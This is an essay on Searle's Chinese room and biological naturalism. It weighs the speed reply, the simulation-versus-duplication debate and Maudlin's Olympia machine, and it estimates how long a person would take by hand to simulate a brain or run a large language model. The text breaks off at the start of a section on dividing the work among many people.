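# Biological naturalism, simulated brains and the speed reply to the Chinese room

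## What is the Chinese room, and why does speed matter to it?

The Chinese room is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle first published in 1980. In it, a person answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. Searle used it to argue that running a computer program is not enough to give anything a mind. *The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it probably the most widely discussed argument in cognitive science since the Turing test.

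Searle's view of the mind is called biological naturalism. It holds that the brain causes consciousness through its physical workings, much as the stomach digests food, so a computer simulation of a brain need not experience anything, however accurate it is. Many philosophers and computer scientists disagree. Some object that the room seems mindless only because a person shuffling paper would work absurdly slowly. This objection, the speed reply, raises the questions of whether a mind has to run at any particular speed and whether a faster mind would have more experience than a slower one. Both questions are worth asking independently of Searle's argument.

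### The room and the argument

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program could answer that he did not, although the story never mentions it. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) accepted such programs as tools for studying the mind, a use he called "weak AI". He objected to strong AI, the thesis that running the right program is by itself enough for having a mind. According to strong AI, Schank's computer literally understands the story.

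Searle tests a theory of mind by imagining that he does whatever the theory claims is sufficient for a mind, and then asking what he would understand. The simplest version is in his *Scientific American* article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The rules identify symbols only by shape, as in "take a squiggle like this from the first basket and put it next to a squiggle like that from the second". People outside hand in small bunches of symbols, and the person follows the rule book to hand other bunches back. Unknown to the person, the incoming symbols are questions, such as one asking for a favourite colour, and the outgoing symbols are answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. The rule book corresponds to the program, the person to the computer, and the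 baskets to the database.

The room passes the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to call a machine intelligent if its conversation could pass for a human's. Yet the person inside understands no Chinese and cannot learn any, because nothing in the room connects the symbols with their meanings. A digital computer running the same program has nothing that the person lacks, so Searle concludes that it does not understand Chinese merely by running the program either.

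The 1990 article also sets the reasoning out formally, in three axioms:

1. Computer programs are syntactic. Their rules deal with the form of symbols and make no reference to meaning.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.

These premises imply that running a program neither constitutes having a mind nor is enough to produce one, and therefore that strong AI is false.

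Searle's argument depends mostly on the claim that syntax does not suffice for semantics. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that Searle simply assumes this. Searle replied that it is a logical truth, and illustrated it with an example. Suppose the person in the room treats the symbols as moves in a chess game, while an onlooker reads them as stock-market predictions. The shuffling is the same in every case, and nothing in it determines which meaning is the real one. This is a decent argument that the bare shapes do not fix a meaning. Critics dispute whether it also applies to a whole working system, with all its internal connections.

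The most popular objection, the systems reply, grants that the person understands no Chinese but credits the understanding to the whole system of person, rule book, baskets and scratch paper. The person is only one component, like the processor in a computer. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and the contents of the baskets, do all the work mentally, and leave the room. The person would then contain the entire system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Cole and Ned Block both think memorising the rules would produce something like multiple personality, with one mind that speaks only English and another that speaks only Chinese. If that is even possible, the English speaker's ignorance does not show that neither mind understands Chinese. Searle thinks the only reason to posit a second mind is that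 the answers are right. Whether right answers are enough was the original question, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

### Two views of what makes a mind

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, just as a doorstop is anything that holds a door open. Computational functionalism, the version that matters here, holds that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever performs it. The computation could run on neurons, silicon chips or, in Searle's favourite example, old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes computational functionalism as the dominant framework of recent decades and biological naturalism as a rival that is now gaining ground.

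Biological naturalism consists of two theses, which Searle, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, states together:

- Lower-level processes in the brain cause conscious states.
- Conscious states are themselves higher-level features of the brain.

Searle uses water to explain how a brain could cause one of its own features. The behaviour of the molecules causes the water to be liquid, but liquidity is not a further substance, and no single molecule is wet. Likewise, no single neuron is thinking about one's grandmother. Searle calls consciousness a feature of the brain to avoid dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate kinds of thing. He also holds that consciousness is an effect, so on his view anything else that is to be conscious needs a suitable cause.

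Searle accepts that something not made of flesh might be able to think, though people often take him to deny it. In the 1990 article he allows that someone might build a thinking machine from silicon chips or vacuum tubes, and calls the matter "up for grabs". In a letter to The New York Review of Books the same year, he denied holding the view that a computer could not be conscious because it has transistors where a brain has neurons. An aeroplane can fly without feathers, but like a bird it must be able to overcome gravity. Similarly, another medium could produce consciousness if it had causal powers at least equal to the brain's. A thing's causal powers are what it can bring about because of its physical make-up. Searle denies that a program could supply those powers just by running, since simulating a process is not the same as duplicating it.

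The biologist John Maynard Smith, whose book review had prompted the letter, wrote back to ask what consciousness depends on, if it depends neither on what the units are nor on how they are arranged. Searle had already conceded that the relevant processes in the brain are "still largely unknown". This gap also affects the argument about speed, because until somebody identifies the powers that matter, nobody can rule out that the rate at which a process runs is one of them.

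*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* defines biological naturalism more strictly than Searle did, as the view that consciousness occurs only in the right kind of biological system. By contrast, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that we can even class Searle's position as a kind of functionalism, about organisms instead of computations, since a different physical substrate could in principle have the required powers.

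The subject of the argument also changed over the years. The 1980 article was about understanding and, more generally, intentionality, which is the property a mental state has when it is about something. By 1990 Searle applied the conclusion to mental contents "conscious or otherwise", and in 2010 he wrote that the room had shown that programs are not sufficient for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument does not directly support this. One could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might have a dog's consciousness without understanding language.

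Searle grants that some conscious states, such as undirected anxiety, are not about anything, so an argument that programs lack meaning does not obviously show that they lack feeling. To show that programs lack feelings of that sort, Searle has to rely on another claim, that a computational model of consciousness is no more conscious than a model of a rainstorm is wet.

### Programs have no speed, but machines do

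None of the three axioms mentions time, because a computation is a sequence of states. In Turing's model, a machine reads a symbol on a tape and follows a rule, such as "print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1". The rule determines what the machine does next but not how quickly. A chip that takes a nanosecond per step and a clerk who takes a minute carry out the same computation if they go through the same states in the same order.

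Edward Lee of Berkeley observes in a set of slides that, in every widely used programming language, correct execution does not depend on how long anything takes. This is a practical nuisance for engineers who need to control timing, for example in code that runs a printing press, because they have to specify it outside the language.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn drew the same conclusion about thought. On his view, as Weiskopf (2004) explains in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, each particular act of dividing 256 by 16 in one's head takes some definite time, but the *type* of mental act has no duration, just as it has no chemistry. Duration is a property of the physical system that carries out the act. Even if every possible thinker took the same time to do the division, that would be a fact about the thinkers, not about the division. Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, who model the mind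 with equations for continuous change, disagree. They insist that cognitive processes "always unfold in real time" and that models built from discrete steps leave out something essential. Weiskopf thinks this dispute is about whether physically very different systems can share the same mental states, rather than about time.

Searle relies on this timelessness. When the Churchlands turned to brain-like networks, whose many units work in parallel, he answered that a machine working one step at a time can compute anything a parallel machine can. One man with a rule book can therefore compute whatever a gymnasium full of men passing messages can. He would take far longer, but under strong AI that doesn't matter, because if the program is sufficient for a mind, it is sufficient at any speed. A defender of strong AI who objects that the room is too slow is adding a physical requirement to a theory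 that appealed to people because it had none.

So when people talk about the speed of a simulated brain, they are talking about a machine, and two different times are involved. *Clock time* is the time that a clock travelling with the machine would measure. *Simulated time* is the time that passes for the modelled brain. Dividing one by the other gives the run speed:

run speed = simulated time ÷ clock time

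A run speed of 1 is real time. Below 1 the simulation lags behind the thing it models, and above 1 it races ahead.

Simulated time and clock time can differ greatly, as simulations of a small piece of cortex show. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of work on one standard model, which represents roughly a hundred thousand neurons and a billion synapses, the contents of the cortex beneath about a square millimetre of brain surface. The paper reports clock time per unit of simulated time, the inverse of run speed. When the model appeared in 2014, one simulated second took several minutes. One system in 2018 took 20 seconds, a run speed of 0.05. By 2023 a cluster of 35 programmable chips took a twentieth of a second, a run speed of 20. In ten seconds of simulated time, the model produces about 2.47 million spikes, the brief electrical pulses by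 which neurons signal. Simulating them would take 200 seconds of clock time on the 2018 system and half a second on the 2023 cluster. Both runs must reproduce the same statistics of neural activity to count as valid, so by that standard they do not differ in any important way.

Run speed does not quite fit the original room. The rule book produces conversation and need not model a brain, so there may be no simulated time to compare with real time. The closest measure would then be how long the room takes to answer compared with a Chinese speaker. Run speed fits better in a variant that Searle discusses, in which the man opens and closes valves in a vast system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Because this system models a brain, one can measure how long the man takes to simulate one second of brain activity.

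### Two separate questions about speed

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether the room's slowness undermines Searle's argument. It might do so because it misleads us into seeing no mind where there is one, or because a system that slow really would lack a mind, although a fast one running the same program would have one. Either way, the dispute is about whether the room understands or experiences anything.

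The other question is how much experience a simulation would have, if any. Suppose a simulation has experiences and runs through a simulated day at a run speed of 1,000, which takes about 86 seconds of clock time. Has it had a day's worth of experience, or a minute and a half's? The Chinese room doesn't settle this, and an answer would not tell us whether Searle was right.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2020), in *timeless flow of consciousness*, imagines a computer made of perfectly rigid, perfectly meshing gears. It would compute instantly, so a single turn of a crank could carry out all the computation of a lifetime. The states would still explain one another in order, but they would not follow one another in time. Pruss concludes that either computational theories of mind are false or the felt flow of consciousness requires no real time, though he allows that a system's internal time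 might be just as real as the time outside it. Perfectly rigid gears are physically impossible, so a computational functionalist can fairly question how much the example should count. But it does show that clock time matters little to a theory based only on the order of states.

If the simulation has no experience, changing its run speed can't stretch or compress any. A biological naturalist would therefore ask the question of amount differently: what would happen if a physical process that does cause experience, in a brain or in something with the same powers, went faster?

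## Why would simulating a brain not duplicate its experience?

Searle's first three axioms are negative. If they hold, a program is not enough for a mind, but they leave open what would be enough. In the *Scientific American* article, Searle adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. Together with the earlier result about programs, it gives him three more conclusions:

1. Any other system that caused minds would need causal powers at least equal to those of brains.
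2. An artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, and it could not do so just by running a program.
3. Brains do not produce minds solely by running a program.

He compares the first of these to a point about engines. To drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does, an electric engine must have at least the same power output, but it need not burn anything or have pistons.

The second conclusion rests on the earlier argument. If running some program supplied the brain's powers, anything running that program would have a mind. The program would then be sufficient for a mind, which the first three axioms rule out. Anyone who doubts those axioms will therefore doubt this conclusion too. The fourth axiom gives them no new reason to accept it, because a computational functionalist can agree that brains cause minds and add that they do so by computing. But if Searle is right, the axiom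 identifies what a program lacks, which is physical power that no refinement of the program will supply.

### Water pipes and pizza

The obvious way to test this diagnosis is to make the program as much like a brain as possible. In his 1980 article, Searle discusses a proposal he calls the brain simulator reply, in which a program simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. The program contains no information about restaurants or hamburgers. If it matches the brain synapse by synapse, we must apparently either grant that the machine understands the story or deny that Chinese speakers do.

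Searle finds this reply odd coming from a supporter of strong AI, since the attraction of strong AI was that we could understand the mind without studying the brain. He answers it by imagining a man who operates a system of water pipes that matches a Chinese speaker's synapses. The man follows a rule book to turn the right valves, and a Chinese answer comes out. He does not understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it absurd to say that the pipes do. If someone says that the man and the pipes together understand, Searle gives the same answer as he gave to the systems reply, that the man could do it all in his imagination. The pipes have the formal structure of the neuron firings but lack the causal properties that let a brain produce understanding.

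The example shows that the pattern of firings can exist without the neurobiology, which nobody denied. The dispute is over which of the two produces understanding, and Searle mostly relies on our finding it ridiculous that plumbing could understand a story. The philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, gives such reactions no weight. He finds it incomprehensible how pulses of water could give rise to a toothache, but no more so than how electrochemical impulses along neurons can.

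Searle also uses examples of familiar processes, such as burning petrol in an engine and digesting a pizza. We could simulate these in as much detail as we liked, but the simulations would not move a car or digest a pizza. He asks why anyone should expect a simulation of the brain to be different. He warns against confusing simulation, which models the formal aspects of a process, with duplication, which would reproduce its effects.

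If this is right, run speed makes no difference to whether a simulation has experience. Suppose a stomach takes four hours to digest a pizza. A simulation at a run speed of 1 also takes four hours, and one at a run speed of 1,000 takes about 14 seconds, but neither digests the pizza. If simulating a brain at normal speed produces no experience, simulating it faster produces none either. By the same reasoning, the Chinese room would not begin to understand if the man worked faster.

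However, a computer is also a physical object, and running it faster changes its physical effects, such as how much heat it gives off. Searle admits that there is no logical reason why a computer could not give off consciousness as well as heat and a humming noise, although he considers the idea scientifically out of the question. If one did, the speed of the hardware might well matter, as it does for many physical processes. But the hardware would then be responsible for the experience, and a different machine running the same program at the same speed might have none.

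### Is experience more like digestion or addition?

Some simulations have the effects of the thing they simulate. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes a program that mimics the logic gates of a desktop calculator. When a user types in 2 + 2, the program returns 4, so it has performed an addition as well as simulated one. Similarly, digital currency is real money, although a digital tikka masala is not a curry.

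According to that paper, whether a simulation duplicates something depends on what it discards. A simulation keeps a thing's abstract relations and discards its material. Simulating a hurricane discards the water and wind, which are essential to a hurricane, while simulating a calculator discards plastic and wiring that don't matter to the arithmetic. So whether a simulated brain has experience depends on whether experience is more like a hurricane or a calculator, and the comparison with rainstorms assumes an answer. The paper concludes that Searle's simulation argument proves nothing either way.

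Searle says that his desk adding machine can calculate but understands nothing, and that a computer that prints "4" doesn't know that the symbol means four. This is a fair distinction between adding and thinking about numbers. But it doesn't show that thinking about numbers, or having a headache, is like digestion, which a computer can simulate without digesting anything.

Maudlin borrows an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A valve lifter is whatever lifts the valves in an engine. It can be made of many materials, but a weak photon can't be one because it can't lift a valve. The physical job limits what can do it and, in a working engine, how quickly it must be done. Running a program requires no particular physical work, only a system with enough distinguishable states, the right connections between them, and an ability to read and change its tape. Digestion is clearly like valve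 lifting, since something has to break the food down. To put experience in the same class, a biological naturalist has to identify some physical work that experience requires, beyond passing through the right states in the right way. Searle never identified any, so his comparison with digestion doesn't show that experience belongs in that class.

Searle has a better argument for separating experience from addition. If I am in pain, I am in pain however anyone else interprets me, whereas whether a machine is adding seems to depend on what its users take the symbols to stand for. Searle insists that the difference between mental and non-mental things must belong to the things themselves, since otherwise an observer could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minds. If computation exists only relative to an interpretation, which is a separate question, then experience cannot consist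 in computation.

### A recipe is not crumbly

David Chalmers, a philosopher who thinks the right computation would be enough for a mind, parodied Searle's axioms in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). In his parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

The parody goes wrong when it moves from the recipe to the act of following it. A recipe is a set of instructions, which can't crumble, but following it is a physical process with physical results. Similarly, a written program does nothing by itself, but a computer running it is a physical system in which voltages cause other voltages. Computational functionalists believe that this system, not the syntax alone, is conscious.

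I think this shows that Searle's three axioms do not settle the matter by logic alone. But it does not show that the computer has a mind, since following a cake recipe with sand does not produce a cake, and Searle could say the same about running the brain's program in silicon. Chalmers must also claim that experience depends on the pattern of causes and not on what the parts are made of. He supports this by imagining a brain in which chips replace the neurons a few at a time, each doing exactly what the old neuron did, so the person's reactions and reports never change. If the experience faded during the process, the person would have no way of noticing, which Chalmers finds hard to believe.

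Searle answered arguments about the running machine by distinguishing its formal symbols from the physics of its hardware. The symbols' only power is to cause the next step of the program. The hardware might have all sorts of powers, but strong AI holds that the hardware is irrelevant, so its defenders cannot appeal to them. Searle repeated the point in 2010, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. We can define the class of machines that run a given program without mentioning what they are made of, so the definition leaves out the specific powers of the brain.

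This overlooks the intermediate possibility that all the machines in that class share a pattern of causation: which states cause which others, and what would happen if somebody interfered. The pattern is physical, since an actual machine either has it or lacks it, but chips and neurons could both have it. A computational functionalist can say that this pattern is the causal power that matters for experience.

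### Does a computer have an organisation of its own?

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, develop this possibility in detail. They separate several relations that the word "simulation" runs together:

- In *external simulation*, an observer interprets the states of one system as standing for the states of another, as when numbers in a climate model stand for air pressure.
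- In *implementation*, the physical states of a system follow the transitions of a computation, for the whole range of inputs and not just on one run.
- In *intrinsic realisation*, those states are also real divisions within the system, which make a difference to how it behaves when someone disturbs it.
- In *duplication*, the second system also copies the physical make-up of the first.

Searle used "duplication" for anything that reproduces the relevant causal powers. If those powers belong to the brain's organisation, then an intrinsic realisation of a brain would be a duplicate in his sense, even without neurons.

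A small example shows what Kanai and Ma mean by organisation. Take a system with two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, and an input that is also 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, while y takes the old value of x, flipped if the input is 1. An outside observer sees only x. If both switches begin at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the observer sees 0, 0, 1, 0. A lookup table that lists the correct output for every possible series of inputs would produce the same sequence. Forcing y to 1 just before the last step would change the real mechanism's last output from 0 to 1. The table has no part corresponding to y that could be changed in this way, so its organisation differs from the mechanism's even though their outputs match.

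Kanai and Ma require a simulated brain to pass tests of this kind for all the internal parts that matter to consciousness. They then prove that if a property depends only on intrinsic organisation, any two systems with the same organisation share it, even if one is called a simulation. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions, and that their argument depends on whether experience is such a property. They do not claim that all simulations are conscious, or that any present computer has the right organisation. If experience turns out to need metabolism, a system must reproduce metabolism too, and an ordinary digital simulation would not meet that requirement.

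Kanai and Ma conclude that a critic must name the structure a simulation lacks, not just point out that it is a simulation. This seems reasonable, but the burden falls on both sides, because they assume that some organisation is sufficient for experience and nobody has identified one. Their formal conditions concern which states follow which, in discrete steps. A simulation could meet them equally well at a run speed of 1 or 1,000, though Kanai and Ma allow that timing may itself be part of the organisation that matters, in which case speed could make a difference.

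Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Searle's side in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They mainly argue that computation is a description of a physical process, and differs from that process as a map differs from its territory. They build on Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which argues that computation exists only once somebody with experience has divided continuous physical processes into meaningful states. On this view, computation depends on experience, so explaining experience by computation gets the dependence backwards.

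In their view, giving the computer a body would not give it experience either. A robot's sensors turn heat, light and pressure into voltages, and a converter turns the voltages into numbers. The program works only on the numbers, and motors turn its output into movement. This argument extends Searle's answer to the suggestion that a robot would understand what a computer does not. Searle answered that if the man in the room received some of his symbols from a television camera, he would just have more symbols to manipulate.

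Bishop and Nasuto object to theories that identify computation with the workings of actual mechanisms. They argue that an observer still has to choose where the system ends, what counts as a state, and how to match states with computational ones. This matters for Kanai and Ma, who need a division into states that no observer has chosen. However, Bishop and Nasuto also distinguish symbols, which have meanings, from signals, which have definite effects. For example, five volts at one point in a chip will cause a change at another point even if nobody has assigned a meaning to either. Their argument works well against the idea that symbols carry meaning by themselves, but Kanai and Ma need only signals. An observer also has to choose boundaries and states when describing a stomach, and that is no reason to doubt that the stomach digests.

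The observer still has some role. A physicist can describe the same chip at the level of single transistors, groups of transistors or patterns across the whole chip, and Kanai and Ma leave open which of these levels is intrinsic to the system. They also allow that one system might support experience at several levels at once. Until Kanai and Ma have a rule for choosing a level, Bishop and Nasuto can object that the supposedly intrinsic organisation still depends on someone's choice.

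### Olympia, a machine with almost nothing to do

Maudlin's argument does not assume that computation depends on an observer's interpretation. He rejects appeals to odd materials, such as pipes and beer cans, as "funny instantiation", and gives no more weight to the oddity of a very slow computer. He also rejects the Chinese room argument. If a man shuffled cards according to a program for toothache, nobody would expect the man's own tooth to hurt, so his feeling no pain would not show that the program produced none.

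Instead, Maudlin asks how little a machine could physically do while still running a program that is supposed to produce, say, a toothache. He argues that three theses cannot all be true:

- **Sufficiency:** there is some program and some starting tape such that any machine running that program on that tape has the toothache while it does so.
- **Necessity:** a system can have the toothache only if it is performing some non-trivial computation.
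- **Supervenience:** two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period.

The first two theses make up a computational theory of consciousness. The third implies that an inert object with no physical effect on a system cannot give the system an experience or take one away. Maudlin describes a machine meant to show that the theses conflict.

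1. Begin with an ordinary machine, Klara, which runs the toothache program. Klara may be clockwork, and as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for one symbol and an empty trough for the other.
2. Let Klara run the program once on the chosen tape, and note which troughs it visits and what it does to each. Rearrange the troughs in the order of the visits. If Klara visits a trough twice, put a second trough where it is needed and join the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same contents.
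3. Replace Klara with an armature, a simple arm that moves from left to right along the troughs. It fills some with a hose and empties others by knocking a rod attached to the drain plug. On this tape it makes exactly the changes that Klara made. But it would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it is not responding to any information. By the necessity thesis, the armature alone has no toothache.
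4. Give every trough a float, already set at the water level that the trough should have when the armature arrives. Attach each float by a chain to its own copy of Klara, stopped at the corresponding point in the program by a block of wood in its gears. If a trough ever has the wrong contents, its float moves, the chain pulls out the block, that copy of Klara takes over, and the armature stops.

The complete machine is Olympia. It now does what the program requires on any tape, so it runs the program. The sufficiency thesis therefore implies that it has a toothache when it runs on the original tape. Yet on that tape no float moves and no copy of Klara starts. The armature travels along the troughs, a latch briefly releases each float, and the rest of the enormous machine stays still.

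Maudlin then hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each stopped copy, where it touches nothing. If a chain ever pulled out a wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program. The computational theory therefore implies that the toothache has gone. But on the original tape everything happens exactly as before, so the supervenience thesis implies that the toothache is still there. Maudlin gets the same result by letting the chains rust. At some moment they become too weak to pull out a block, and the toothache supposedly stops, although nothing has pulled on them and nothing ever will.

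One could reply that a machine that *would* have behaved differently is already doing something physically different. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball table. If we remove a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though another shot would now go elsewhere. One could also give up supervenience, but a computational functionalist would find that hard to accept. Functionalists of this kind usually argue that it cannot matter whether neurons or chips carry the signals, but if a piece of metal that touches nothing can end a toothache, replacing every neuron with silicon might end it too.

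*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the underlying puzzle, following the philosopher Colin Klein. Whether something is computing depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, while its consciousness seems to depend only on what actually happens.

Computational functionalists have replied to Maudlin in several ways. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that he confuses an algorithm for working out a function, which covers every possible input, with the computation a machine actually carries out, which is one particular series of steps. A functionalist could use this distinction to tie consciousness to the steps, so that neither the idle copies nor the pieces of metal would affect it. But they would then have to explain why the armature, which blindly fills and empties troughs, is not conscious as well.

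*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) offers another response, that a machine may be doing an interesting computation if it checks at every step whether it has gone off course, even when its backup machinery is disabled. A mere replay makes no such checks. In Olympia's case, the toothache would be present with or without the extra metal, because the latches release the floats in both cases. There would be no toothache with the bare armature. This response is consistent with all the physical facts, and I find it more promising than denying supervenience. But it means that a row of floats that never move makes the difference between a toothache and nothing. That is hard to believe, although anyone who agrees with Maudlin about funny instantiation can hardly object on that ground.

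Klein's own objection, as *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports it, is that Olympia resembles an oracle machine, a computer that can look up answers it has not worked out. Klara did the real computing, and Olympia uses the results, so Olympia may not be performing the kind of computation that consciousness could depend on. Kanai and Ma reach a similar conclusion by counting a part towards a system's organisation only if it is active in producing the present state. They mistakenly describe the armature as the idle part. In Maudlin's machine, the armature carries out nearly all the activity and the copies of Klara are idle. Their rule gives the result they want when it is applied to the copies, because Olympia then does not have Klara's organisation and need not share Klara's toothache.

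Both responses abandon the sufficiency thesis as Maudlin states it, because Olympia does run the program. They keep the view that a system must have active causes arranged in the right way, which is close to what Maudlin himself finds plausible. The rule about idle parts also raises a problem for brains. Maudlin imagines two recordings of a brain that match neuron for neuron, made before and after somebody cuts a connection that played no part in either. It would be bizarre if the person were conscious only the first time, and the rule avoids this because it doesn't count the silent connection. But at any moment many of a brain's connections are silent, and they help determine how it would respond to a different stimulus. Kanai and Ma need those responses to be part of the brain's organisation, so they cannot ignore every silent connection.

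### Which of these arguments favour biology?

Most arguments that running a program is not enough for consciousness do not rule out conscious machines. Maudlin says explicitly that, for all he has shown, a silicon or hydraulic brain may be conscious. He argues only against the claim that running the program is enough, so his argument would not apply to a system of pipes with the same active causal connections as a brain. Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* also does not rely on consciousness being exclusive to biology, according to its abstract, which says that any conscious machine would owe its experience to its physical constitution. Bishop and Nasuto give biology a larger role, since they think that consciousness depends on self-organising processes grounded in metabolism, but they too leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness.

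Searle's case for biology rests partly on the empirical point that the brain's anatomy and chemistry are extremely specific. Certain kinds of thirst, for example, come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, under the influence of a peptide called angiotensin II. This is good evidence about how our brains cause thirst, but it isn't evidence that nothing else could cause it. Searle accepted this, and compared the question with whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

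Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, give an argument that does require living things. They hold that only a living body, which continually maintains itself, can be a subject of experience, so an AI can at best mimic one. But their argument rests on a form of idealism, in which experience is fundamental and matter is how it appears from outside. A biological naturalist who holds, as Searle does, that the brain produces experience cannot accept that premise.

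## How slow would the Chinese room be?

The speed reply starts from the claim that a person working by hand would run the program absurdly slowly. A rough estimate of the running time is the number of steps the program takes multiplied by the time the person spends on each. Here a step is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the man in the room is assumed to take ten seconds over it, including the time to find the numbers and write down the result. He is also assumed never to sleep, make a mistake or die. He would probably need more than ten seconds to multiply on paper. The total time is proportional to the time per step, so a man who took a minute per step would be six times slower.

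### One person simulating a brain

In the version with the water pipes, the man simulates a Chinese speaker's brain. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski put the brain's average processing rate at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a figure that the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) reports in *Fast Thinking*. For one second of brain activity, the man therefore needs:

10¹⁵ operations × 10 seconds = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 320 million years

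The man in the room would have a run speed of 10⁻¹⁶, so he would take 19 billion years to simulate a minute of brain activity, which is longer than the universe has existed.

The standard model of a square millimetre of cortex helps to explain where a number like 10¹⁵ comes from. It produces about 247,000 spikes per simulated second, and each spike reaches about 10,000 synapses, so the model delivers about 2.5 billion signals. If each delivery takes one operation, the man needs about 800 years to simulate one second of this patch. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the whole human cortex between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. At the same rate of firing, the cortex would need between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a range that includes Sejnowski's figure.

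Nobody knows the right number, partly because brains don't do arithmetic on numbers. Any estimate has to translate what neurons do into operations, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that there are several ways to do that. The paper uses 10¹⁵, a figure from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, with less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹. However, Carlsmith was estimating the computing needed to match the brain's performance at tasks, and a faithful simulation might need much more. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the requirements for simulation "radically uncertain" and repeats a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ from a 2008 roadmap. The answer depends on how much biological detail the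 simulation must include.

The table shows how far the choice of estimate moves the result. The last column supposes that eight billion people divide the work perfectly.

| Operations per second of brain activity | Source of the figure | Time for one person | Time for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, bottom of the plausible range | 3.2 million years | 3.5 hours |
| 10¹⁵ | Sejnowski; more likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 320 million years | 2 weeks |
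| 10¹⁶ | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, central value | 3.2 billion years | 5 months |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, top of the plausible range | 32 billion years | 4 years |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 320 trillion years | 40,000 years |
| 10³⁰ | Top of the range in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* | 3.2 × 10²³ years | 40 trillion years |

The estimates differ by seventeen powers of ten, but on every estimate a man working alone would die long before he finished simulating one second of brain activity. Someone who thinks the brain's chemistry matters to the mind might insist on the estimates in the lower rows of the table. Searle wouldn't, because he thinks that even simulating every molecule in the brain would not by itself produce a mind.

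### One person running a language model

The original room only has to hold a conversation, which may take far fewer steps than simulating a brain. Nobody could have counted those steps in 1980, because no program conversed fluently in Chinese, but large language models now do. Such a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by doing arithmetic with its parameters, which are numbers set during training.

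*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a rule of thumb of about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter for each token, plus an extra amount that grows with the length of the text. Most of the extra amount is for attention, which relates a token to the ones before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, left attention out of its estimates because it was typically less than 10% of the total. The man can also ignore it for a short exchange of questions and answers.

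Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current model that anyone can download. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is a further-trained version of an earlier model, and the specification of that model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Only 104 billion of them are active for any one token, because the model divides most of its parameters among 896 "experts" and consults 16 of them at a time. So the man owns an enormous rule book but opens only a small part of it for each token. His time per token is:

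2 × 104 billion operations × 10 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 66,000 years

A smaller model, with 30 billion active parameters, would take him about 19,000 years a token. He also has to work through the tokens of the question, so with Kimi K3 a question of ten tokens and a reply of ten would take about 1.3 million years. Kimi always writes out some reasoning before it answers, and a thousand tokens of reasoning would add 66 million years.

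None of this establishes the minimum time a conversation could take. Carlsmith notes that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, and nobody knows the shortest program for fluent Chinese. But to answer a question within a minute, the man has time for only six operations. The obvious way to save steps is to write the answers down in advance, but the book would then be impossibly large. A table covering every twenty-character string drawn from 3,000 common characters would need more than 10⁶⁹ entries, and it would cover only the first question.

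### Sharing the work

The man could also get help. Writers in this debate imagined crowds of people acting as a computer both before and after Searle's article, though for quite different purposes.

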